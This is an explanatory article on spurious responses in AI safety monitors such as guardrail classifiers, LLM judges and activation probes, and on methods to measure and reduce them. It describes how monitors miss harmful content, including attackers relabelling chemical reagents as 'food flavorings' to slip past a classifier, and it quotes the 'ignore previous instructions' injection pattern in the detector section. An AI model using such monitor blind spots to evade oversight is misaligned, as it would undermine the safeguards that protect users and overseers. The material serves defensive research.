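# Spurious feature responses in AI safety monitors and classifiers, and how to bound them

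## What AI safety monitors do and what counts as a spurious response

An AI safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for some safety-relevant property and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A monitor might detect requests for help with a cyberattack, replies that give such help, or deception by the model. Developers run monitors alongside their models because they cannot yet train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for Google DeepMind's work on monitors. An alarm can block a reply, pass the conversation to a less capable model or call in a human reviewer.

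Monitors also respond to things other than the property they are meant to detect. A monitor for dangerous biology questions might give a high score to anything that sounds like a laboratory manual, including a student's homework. This is a spurious response, in which a feature of the input changes the score even though the property of interest stays the same. A monitor can have this fault and still do very well on the tests developers usually run.

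### The kinds of monitor

A guardrail classifier is a model trained to label the text of prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built by fine-tuning its small model Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier first scores the user's prompt alone. It then scores the reply in batches of tokens (word fragments) as the main model writes it, using the whole conversation as context.

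A safety judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade whether a reply is harmful. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge receives the reply with written instructions and returns a score, label, ranking or explanation. In a typical set-up, from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded replies from five other models on whether each model declined and whether it provided harmful content that someone could use. On the second question, its agreement with human raters was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Researchers mostly use judges to evaluate models before release, but a judge can also screen live requests. Kramár and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fixed detection prompt. Their judge answered yes or no directly, so it had no threshold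 to adjust.

An activation probe does not read the text itself. It reads the activations of the model under watch, meaning the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its layers. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each token's activation vector x by a vector of weights w, averages over the n tokens, adds a constant b and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

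score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b )

Training finds the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless examples. Linear probes are attractive because they add little cost, since the main model computes its activations anyway. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger model. The paper's linear probes performed as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, at almost no extra cost.

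Companies combine these parts. In the design that Anthropic describes as its next generation of classifiers, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore adds only some computation. If the probe misses a harmful exchange, the stronger classifier never receives it and can't correct the error.

### From a score to an alarm

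Suppose a monitor gives five harmful requests scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and five benign requests scores of 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags four of the five harmful requests, so its true-positive rate (TPR) is 80%. It also flags one of the five benign requests, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. With the threshold at 0.75, the monitor no longer flags any benign requests, but it misses a second harmful one, so the FPR falls to 0% and the TPR to 60%.

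Researchers often summarize performance with a single number that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random target case scores higher than a random benign one. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a benign request, so the AUROC is 0.92. A coin flip would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

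AUROC does not change with the mix of harmful and benign cases. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to find faulty tool calls, counts this as an advantage, and it is one when comparing models whose error rates differ. But AUROC does not show the main difficulty of running a monitor, which is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones because nearly all real traffic is benign. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 112 is real. At an FPR of 0.1%, about one in 12 would be real.

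The share of a monitor's alerts that are correct depends on how rare the target is, and published figures can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on AI agents that go rogue, reports a judge with a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of the cases were rogue, which the study calls a realistic base rate, and 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume instead that harmful inputs are a negligible share of production traffic, which seems closer to the truth for a public chatbot. If one case in ten thousand were rogue, fewer than one in 500 of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

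Developers therefore work at very low false-positive rates. For several of their classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. WildChat was their calibration set, the benign inputs used to set the threshold. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These figures are flag rates, which nearly equal false-positive rates when almost all traffic is benign. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss.

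A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at low FPRs. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one data set but caught only 64% of target cases at the threshold meant to hold the FPR to 5%. Measuring performance at low FPRs directly takes a lot of benign data. With fewer than 100 benign examples, a single false alarm puts the FPR above 1%, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does not report TPR at 1% FPR for test sets that small.

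### Targets and interfering features

A monitor's *target* is the property it is meant to detect. An *interfering feature* is any other feature of the input that changes the monitor's score, such as tone, format, vocabulary or topic. *Cross-sensitivity* is how much the score changes when the interfering feature changes and the target does not. Engineers use the same term for gas sensors. For example, a carbon monoxide sensor that also reacts to hydrogen has a cross-sensitivity to hydrogen.

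An interfering feature that raises the score does harm in two ways. The more familiar one is a false alarm, which occurs when the feature is present without the target. Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on ordinary benign prompts and on benign cybersecurity questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.09% of the security questions. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% and 6.71%, respectively. Topic is the obvious explanation for the difference, but this comparison can't confirm it, because the two sets of prompts differ in other respects and the security questions superficially resemble attacks. Isolating the effect of topic would require matched edits, which are rewrites that change one named feature and leave the rest alone.

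The other harm is a missed detection, which can happen when the target appears without the spurious feature. If a monitor has learned to expect alarming vocabulary, it will score a dangerous exchange in bland vocabulary too low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an earlier Anthropic system. Attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the classifier that checked replies did not flag the text. That classifier could not see the prompt, so the failure was partly due to missing information rather than a spurious response. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports a clearer case, in which toxicity probes tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

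Moving the threshold only trades blocking harmless requests for missing harmful ones, or the reverse. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that its main probes blocked most of the harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic. Alternative classifiers blocked fewer of these but missed many of the harmful requests.

### Errors that are not spurious responses

Monitors also make random errors, which have no consistent direction and need a different remedy. A judge may pass a reply today and fail it tomorrow, or change its verdict for one paraphrase but not another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures this kind of self-consistency by giving judges paraphrases and translations of the same material. Inconsistency can come from random error or from an interfering feature. If verdicts vary in both directions, the error is random,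 and averaging over several runs or rewrites will reduce it. If translation into a particular language consistently raises the score, the language is an interfering feature, and averaging over texts in that language will not remove the effect.

A disputed label is a disagreement about whether the target is present. Much of biology is dual-use, and Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 post about the safeguards on its model Fable 5 that the line between beneficial and harmful uses is not always easy to draw. A monitor that flags a borderline virology question may be applying a stricter definition than the user would like. Operators can't easily fix this by giving the monitor a new definition. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from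 the one they had learned in training.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) documents a related fault in monitors that check text against written rules. It is the reverse of cross-sensitivity, because the target changes but the score does not. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A guardrail classifier correctly flags the case, but it still does so after the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. Some of these classifiers never receive the rule, so for them the result shows only that checking a given rule is outside their scope. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule, and it cited the right clause 91 to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

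Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The system card for the later Fable 5.1 counts a flagged use as a false positive only if the classifier "is not intended to block" it. When a harmless question falls inside the margin, the alarm reflects this policy. The monitor may also have a spurious response, but that depends on why the question received its score, which the alarm alone does not show.

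### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

One might hope that a thorough accuracy test would expose any serious cross-sensitivity. A small example from Klein shows why it need not. Let the target T and the interfering feature N each be either present (1) or absent (0). One monitor outputs the score T. Another outputs T + αN, where α is some number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 the scores are:

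| Input | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, feature absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, feature present | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Target, feature absent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Target, feature present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The second monitor gives every target case a score of at least 1 and every benign case a score of at most 0.6. Like the first monitor, it ranks all target cases above all benign ones, so both have an AUROC of 1. The same holds for any α between 0 and 1. But when N changes and T does not, the first monitor's score stays the same while the second's changes by α. AUROC would not reveal this difference even on a larger test set, since both monitors rank every possible pair of target and benign inputs correctly. Accuracy at a fixed threshold may not reveal it either, because the second monitor makes no mistakes at any threshold between 0.6 and 1.

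A developer who chooses that threshold from limited data can get it wrong. Suppose the test set contains no inputs with the feature. Benign cases score 0 and target cases score 1, so 0.5 looks like a sensible threshold. In use, every benign input with the feature then scores 0.6 and sets off the alarm. Suppose instead that every test input has the feature, perhaps because they all came from one template. The scores are then 0.6 and 1.6, the midpoint is 1.1, and in use the monitor misses every target case that lacks the feature. The first monitor would have worked in both situations with a threshold of 0.5. Real scores are also noisy, and the second monitor has less room for noise because the gap between its highest benign score and its lowest target score has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

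A developer who suspects that a particular feature affects the score can add it to some inputs, remove it from others and see whether the score changes. But the list of possible features is open-ended, and finding no spurious response to tone is not obviously evidence about format or dialect. So the first question is what a developer can conclude about features that nobody thought to test.

The second question is whether such a statement still holds in a new setting. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) offers a way to test this, which is to keep the threshold fixed, update the underlying model, and check whether the FPR and TPR stay the same. There is reason to doubt that they will, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with high validation scores could fail when grading the distorted replies that adversarial attacks produce.

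## How the response arises and how it is measured for a named feature

A spurious response can arise without any mistake in training. Suppose that dangerous requests in the training data often contain technical vocabulary and harmless ones seldom do. A monitor that treats technical vocabulary as a sign of danger then makes fewer errors on that data than one that ignores it, so training favours the spurious response. A model with only two features is enough to work out how strong the response will be and which inputs the monitor will misclassify because of it.

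### The response in a two-feature model

The label y is +1 for a target case and −1 for a benign one, and the two are equally common. The cue a is +1 when the interfering feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and it agrees with the label with probability ρ. The monitor receives only a core feature, x₁ = y + noise, and a cue feature, x₂ = a + noise. The noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The monitor computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and raises an alarm when the score is positive.

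Suppose training finds the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and y. Write c = 2ρ − 1, which is the correlation between cue and label. Each feature has variance 2, the covariance between them is c, and their covariances with the label are 1 and c. The best weights therefore satisfy two equations:

2w₁ + c·w₂ = 1

c·w₁ + 2w₂ = c

The solution is w₁ = (2 − c²)/(4 − c²) and w₂ = c/(4 − c²). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no alarm, so only their ratio counts. With the core weight set to 1, the cue weight is

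w = c/(2 − c²) = (2ρ − 1)/(1 + 4ρ(1 − ρ))

The cue's weight is zero at ρ = 0.5, where the cue carries no information about the label. It rises to 0.22 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.59 at ρ = 0.9.

A benign input has an average score of −1 + w·a, and the noise in its score has a standard deviation of √(1 + w²), so the false-positive rates follow from the normal distribution. A monitor that ignores the cue flags 15.9% of benign inputs. At ρ = 0.9, using the cue lowers this to about 11.3% but makes errors more common on inputs where the cue and label disagree. The monitor flags 36% of benign inputs with the cue and 8.6% of those without it. The average improves only because nine in ten benign inputs lack the cue. By symmetry, the monitor also misses 36% of the target cases that lack the cue.

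The lower average lasts only while the cue is rare among benign inputs. Once more than about 27% of benign inputs contain it, this monitor raises more false alarms than one that ignores the cue. If the cue is technical vocabulary, the share could easily be higher than that in a university laboratory.

The cue weight also grows when the target is harder to detect. Raising the variance of the noise on the core feature from 1 to 4 increases the cue weight at ρ = 0.9 from 0.59 to 2.35, and the monitor then flags 67% of the benign inputs that carry the cue. Deception is presumably harder to detect in a text than topic is, so a cue would help a deception monitor more than it would help a topic classifier.

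A classifier can put weight on the cue even when the core features alone classify every training example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for max-margin training, which finds the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. If the cue agrees with the label on those examples, giving it some weight widens the gap.

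*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger image classifiers depended more on the cue, even though a larger model can represent the target better. The models were overparameterised, meaning they had more than enough parameters to fit every training example. One task was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour went with gender in most of the training data. The other was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, where the background usually matched the bird. The researchers split each data set into the four combinations of label and cue, gave the rare combinations extra weight in training, and recorded the error on the combination where the model did worst.

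On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The error exceeded 60% in networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly, even though average error fell as the networks grew. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how many examples a model has to memorise. A model that uses the spurious cue fits the large groups and has to memorise only the few exceptions, such as blonde men. A model that uses a noisier core feature has to memorise a fraction of the examples in every group. Training leads to the solution that needs less memorising. In a linear version of the problem with a strong, clean cue and very few exceptions, they prove that a sufficiently overparameterised model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small model can stay below one quarter.

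Giving the exceptions extra weight doesn't help such a model, because once it fits every example, the example weights no longer affect which boundary training settles on. Removing data from the larger groups does help. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, and a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's on the full data. An activation probe is small for a neural network, but it has one weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector. With a few thousand training examples and little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), it may well fit every example too, in which case reweighting the examples wouldn't help.

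### Measures that separate the two monitors

AUROC ranks the two monitors in the wrong order if the goal is low cross-sensitivity. At ρ = 0.9, the monitor that uses the cue has an AUROC of 0.96, and the one that ignores it has 0.92. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with personality and ability tests. They ask about a test's construct validity, meaning whether its score supports the interpretation people give it. Part of the evidence, called discriminant evidence, is that a test of one trait does not depend on a second, related trait once the first is held fixed. Scores on tests of the two traits may still correlate, because the traits do. Klein applies this standard to activation probes and defines several measures for a target T and an interfering feature N, which correspond to y and a in the model above.

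The most direct measure, CF_N, comes from matched edits that flip N:

CF_N = (average change in score when only N flips) / Δ_T

where Δ_T is the difference in average score between target and non-target inputs, taken over a pool in which T and N are uncorrelated. A positive sign means that the score moved towards the target when N took the value that accompanied the target in training. A CF_N of 0 means no net shift, and at 1 the interfering feature moves the score as far as the target does. In the two-feature model, flipping the cue changes the score by 2w and flipping the label changes it by 2, so CF_N is simply the cue weight. Because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, Klein also reports |CF_N|, which averages the size of the shifts and ignores their direction.

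Leakage needs labels for N but no edits. Among inputs with the same value of T, it asks how well the score ranks those with N above those without:

|Leak| = ½ Σ |AUROC(score → N, with T = t) − 0.5|

with the sum running over the two values of T. It is cheaper than editing but less conclusive, since texts that differ in N usually differ in other ways as well. The reversed-correlation test, which Klein calls CONFLICT, is the AUROC for T on just those inputs where T and N disagree. A probe that depends heavily on N does badly there. But a score that simply reported the opposite of N would get full marks, so Klein treats it as a stress test and not as a measure of validity.

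| Two-feature model, ρ = 0.9 | Ignores the cue | Uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Average FPR | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| FPR on benign inputs with the cue | 15.9% | 36% |
| CF_N | 0 | 0.59 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.26 |
| Reversed-correlation AUROC | 0.92 | 0.69 |

An edit-based measure also needs a baseline, because a model's output may change after almost any edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of the medical exam questions in one set when researchers altered only the patient's gender. The paper argues that this does not justify concluding that the model is especially sensitive to gender. It proposes comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar number of tokens but leaves the feature unchanged. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier study of demographic and stylistic effects this way, only 5 of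 120 tests remained statistically significant. Klein uses a placebo edit as the baseline, which replaces neutral words with synonyms and is meant to change neither T nor N.

### Probes with equal accuracy and unequal sensitivity

Klein tested these measures on four pairs of target and interfering features. None of the features is a safety property, but each pair has labels for both features and a way to make the edits.

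| Texts | Target | Interfering feature | Edits kept after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 86 of 210 |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | 834 of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words | 736 of 1,083 |

Crowd workers had already written the edits to the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, Klein had a language model propose replacements, such as swapped pronouns and first names in the biographies, or "fails" for "doesn't work" in an Amazon review. The probes used the activations of two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven depths. Combining these depths with three standard ways of fitting a linear probe, two of them at several settings, gave 70 standard probes per model in each pair. Klein trained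 each probe on samples of 2,000 texts in which T and N agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the texts. The resulting correlation between T and N is the ρ of the two-feature model.

At 90% agreement, probes with practically the same AUROC differed widely in sensitivity. Klein counted two probes as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between their AUROCs lay within 0.01 of zero. On the restaurant reviews, the Qwen probes equivalent to the best one had CF_N values from 0.54 to 0.83. For some of them, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. On the biographies, where 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, swapping the subject's gender moved the score by 9 to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. For first-person words, the range was 0.11 to 0.22 with Qwen and 0.06 to 0.25 with Gemma. Only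 negation produced values that were all small, at most 0.12.

More accurate probes are not reliably less sensitive to the named feature. Across the competitive probes (those with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best), the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. The more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the opinion of the food on the restaurant reviews, but more sensitive to gender on the biographies with Gemma. The exact coefficients are unreliable because many of these probes are close variants of one another, but even the sign of the correlation varies, so AUROC cannot be used as a proxy for low sensitivity.

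Checking that the probe responds to its target doesn't help either. On the restaurant reviews, every probe with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best responded fully to edits that reversed the opinion of the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19 on the same scale, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two Amazon pairs show that the response comes from the correlation in the probe's own training set, as in the two-feature model, rather than from how the feature and target are related in ordinary language. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words appear in 66% and 68%, so a response learned from ordinary language would be larger for negation. When Klein sampled the training data so that each feature in turn agreed with the label 90% of the time, the median CF_N was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06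 for negation. A monitor can therefore acquire a response to a feature with no natural link to danger if, for example, all the dangerous examples in its training set came from one generator that tends to use a particular phrasing.

### Balanced data and better selection

Removing the training correlation removed most of the response, as expected if the correlation causes the response. With T and N uncorrelated in training, the best probes for the biographies and both Amazon pairs had CF_N values within 0.08 of zero. Moderate correlation produced a much smaller response than strong correlation. On the biographies, the highest CF_N among the best Qwen probes was 0.14 at 70% agreement and 0.42 at 90%. The formula for w gives the same steep rise.

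The restaurant reviews were the exception, as the best Qwen probes still had values between 0.02 and 0.28 on them after balanced training. Individual scores moved more than that average suggests, with a median |CF_N| of 0.25, against 0.06 for placebo edits, though the placebos were smaller changes to the text. Klein points to a second, geometric source of cross-sensitivity. Suppose an activation is T·u + N·v plus noise, where u and v are unit vectors. With balanced data, a probe built from the difference between the two class averages has weights along u. Flipping T changes its score by u·u = 1, and flipping N changes it by u·v, the cosine of the angle between u and v. The probe therefore responds to N unless u and v are perpendicular, however well the developer balanced the data.

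In Klein's simulations, CF_N rose by more than 0.8 as the overlap increased, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions ranged from 0.65 to 0.83. Logistic probes are less affected by such overlap than probes built from class averages, because they can tilt their weights away from v when the target is easy to decode.

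Work on lie detection suggests the same about a property that safety monitors do target. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that nearly all the earlier probes it tried scored below chance on a test of whether they confuse truth with compliance. It used training data designed to separate truth from compliance and other confounders, so that probes would not track the confounders.

Developers who can't balance their data can at least choose among probes more carefully. They usually keep the probe with the highest AUROC on development data. Klein compared this with keeping the probe that did best on the reversed-correlation test, which needs labels for the interfering feature but no edits. Choosing by the reversed-correlation test lowered the Qwen probe's CF_N from 0.22 to 0.13 on the biographies and from 0.69 to 0.54 on the restaurant reviews, and it reduced AUROC by at most 0.012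 on average. Choosing by lowest leakage was less reliable and raised sensitivity to negation. The reversed-correlation test improves selection with little effort, but the service score for restaurant reviews still moves by 0.54 when only the food changes, so it remains a poor measure of service.

### Erasing the feature from the activations

A more direct remedy is to remove the interfering feature from the activations before the probe reads them. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a formula for a transformation after which no linear classifier can predict the erased feature better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Equal averages are sufficient because the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average activation, and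 under any convex loss, replacing each score by its group average cannot increase the loss. If every group has the same average activation, a constant therefore does as well as any linear score.

The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, P keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result. Of the linear transformations that achieve the guarantee (allowing a constant shift), this one changes the activations least in mean square.

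Equal averages are the wrong goal for a monitor, though, when the cue and the target are correlated. In the two-feature model at ρ = 0.9, most inputs with the cue are target cases, so a good score should be higher for them on average. The only scores with equal averages are multiples of x₁ − 0.8x₂, which subtract the cue. A monitor that uses such a score has a CF_N of −0.8, so erasure has reversed the sign of the spurious response and made it larger. The monitor flags 44% of the benign inputs that lack the cue and misses 44% of the target cases that have it.

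*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If the target and feature are associated, a linear score can have equal averages across the feature both overall and within each class of the target only if it loses its power to separate the classes. The paper is about privacy in shared medical data, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor. In one experiment the target was a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and the feature was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for the collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones.

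The alternative is to equalise the averages separately among target cases and among benign ones. In the two-feature model, this removes x₂ and leaves x₁ untouched, as one would want. On the X-rays, it brought the AUROC back up to 0.865. Klein also erased the average differences within each class and then trained a logistic probe on what remained. With Qwen at 90% agreement, the CF_N of the logistic probe fell from 0.22 to 0.07 on the biographies and from 0.17 to 0.07 for first-person words, with no meaningful loss of AUROC. On the restaurant reviews, it fell from 0.83 to 0.34. When the reversed-correlation test was used to choose among all the standard and erased probes, the choice was always an erased one.

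So the response shrank but did not vanish. One reason is that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the erasure. At 90% agreement, a balanced sample of 2,000 texts contains 100 examples of each rare combination, and the method has to use them to estimate an average over thousands of dimensions. He and colleagues had about 100 examples of their rare group, in 768 dimensions. When they fitted and tested their within-class erasure on the same images, a linear classifier could find the chest tube no better than chance within each class, but on new images its AUROC was 0.624. A second reason may be that each edit moves an activation in its own direction, so erasing the average difference between texts about men and texts about women need not cancel the effect of changing the pronouns in one biography. Neither study isolates this effect.

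The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear monitors. On photographs of faces, He et al. found that after LEACE a linear classifier recovered an attribute only slightly better than chance, while a small neural network still reached an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. Erasing a feature from the activations therefore gives little assurance that a monitor with hidden layers can no longer use it.

Earlier erasure methods were worse because they relied on a trained probe to find the feature. The best-known one trains a linear probe for the feature, removes that probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues object that the probe can itself respond spuriously. A gender probe trained on data in which gender is correlated with profession will put some weight on profession, so removing its direction damages the profession signal and mixes gender into what is left. In the two-feature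 model, a cue probe at ρ = 0.9 puts a weight of 1 on x₂ and 0.59 on x₁. Removing that direction turns a clean monitor, which used only x₁, into one that scores x₁ − 0.59x₂.

Kumar and colleagues showed the same thing experimentally. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature, which a sound method should have left unchanged. In one synthetic data set with 80% agreement, by the time accuracy first dropped, changing the unwanted feature moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. With more rounds of removal, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Training the classifier against an adversary that tries to detect the feature also failed, and in one test it made a clean classifier start using the feature.

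They recommend this check for any removal method, and Klein's balanced-training results are a mild version of it. On the biographies and Amazon reviews, where the logistic probes were already close to clean, within-class erasure changed CF_N by no more than 0.03. That is reassuring, but balanced data lacks the correlation, and Kumar and colleagues saw the damage grow as the correlation got stronger.

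### Edits that change more than the named feature

Every CF_N value assumes that the edit changed only the interfering feature. This is easy to arrange when the feature is a separate piece of text. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the cue in the mathematics problems is a sentence giving someone's opinion, which the researchers delete or replace. Most features run through the whole text and are harder to edit alone. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people inspected edits that a language model had made to scientific papers and found 91.3% of them plausible but only 79.4% minimal, so about a fifth changed more than they needed to.

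Some features may not be separable from the target. To test toxicity probes, Klein also swapped the names of groups in online comments, for instance replacing "Muslims" with "Christians". Only 13% of the swaps survived filtering in one direction and 29% in the other. A comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple makes a different claim if the couple is changed to a straight one. Klein left the results out of the main analysis.

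The filter uses two language models as judges, which compare the original and edited texts without being told which is which or what should have changed. For the biographies and restaurant reviews, Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was the same, the interfering feature had changed, there was no other major difference and the text still read fluently. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check whether the feature had flipped, and both judges also had to find the strength of the opinion unchanged. The judges often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was between 0.06 and 0.55), mostly because one was much stricter. Requiring both to agree makes the filter conservative, but it also means the surviving edits may not be typical.

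Klein tested the filter on restaurant reviews that have human labels for both the original and the edited versions. By those labels, 94% of the edits that passed were correct, compared with 83% before filtering, but the filter also rejected half of the correct edits. Klein then planted known errors in edits that had already passed. A reversed opinion or garbled text got past both judges at most 10% of the time, and an opinion made stronger or weaker at most 18%. Small changes of fact, which the rules allow, passed between 52% and 88% of the time.

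Two more language models reviewed 100 of the accepted Amazon edits and rated 2 to 14% of the first-person edits and 12 to 22% of the negation edits as wrong. Most of the problems came from adding a negation. Changing "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary" weakens the praise, so a sentiment probe should respond. Removing a negation can strengthen the criticism, as when "not good" becomes "bad". Klein thinks this probably explains why negation edits still moved the scores slightly after balanced training. The small CF_N values for negation are therefore hard to interpret, because part of the shift may be a correct response to a changed opinion.

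To test how much these faults affect the main result, Klein recomputed everything with no filter, with each judge alone, and with both. The ranking of probes by CF_N hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. Choosing by the reversed-correlation test from a pool that included erased probes lowered CF_N in all eight combinations of model and setting. The CF_N values also changed little, except on the restaurant reviews, where the best Gemma and Qwen probes ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the filtered ones. The finding that equally accurate probes differ in sensitivity looks solid, but any single CF_N from the restaurant reviews is a rough estimate.

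Apart from the restaurant labels, nearly all of this checking relies on language models, and one judge belongs to the same family as one of the models under test. Klein prepared a sample for human annotation but reports no new annotation. *RATE* (2024), which estimates how features of a reply affect the scores that reward models give it, checks its rewrites without a judge by rewriting them again to change the feature back. If this does not restore the original score, the rewriting has altered something besides the feature.

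Even with better edits, each test would cover only one named feature, which is the limit Klein puts first. Someone has to think of the feature, label it and find a way to change only that feature. Automated searches can suggest candidates, but each one still has to be labeled and changed separately. The study does not cover nonlinear probes, and Klein describes a probe's sensitivity to unexamined features as unknown.

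## What text classifiers and language-model judges respond to

Toxicity classifiers are an early and well-documented example of spurious responses. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues found that a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in 0.5% of all comments, so treating it as a sign of toxicity reduced training error. The researchers reduced this bias, with little effect on overall accuracy, by training on additional harmless text from Wikipedia articles that used the same identity terms. Current safety classifiers have the same problem with other words, such as "ignore" and "kill".

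### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions, often from inside a web page or document it reads. The best-known kind tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Several companies offer small classifiers that scan for such text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) showed that one of these classifiers, ProtectAIv2, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

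To find other words with this effect, they took a collection of known injections and a collection of ordinary requests, and ranked the words in each by frequency. For each word w they computed

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank in the malicious one. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a word that ranks 4,000th among ordinary requests and 100th among injections gets a difference of 3,900. A large positive difference makes the word a candidate trigger. GPT-4o-mini then discarded candidates that it did not associate with attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. The final list had 113 words.

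GPT-4o-mini wrote benign sentences around these words, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. After a second check by the model and a manual review, the 339 sentences became a test called NotInject. Since every sentence is benign, the share that a detector flags is its FPR on this test. The table compares this with the detector's FPR on ordinary benign text and the share of real attacks it caught.

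| Detector | Ordinary benign text flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
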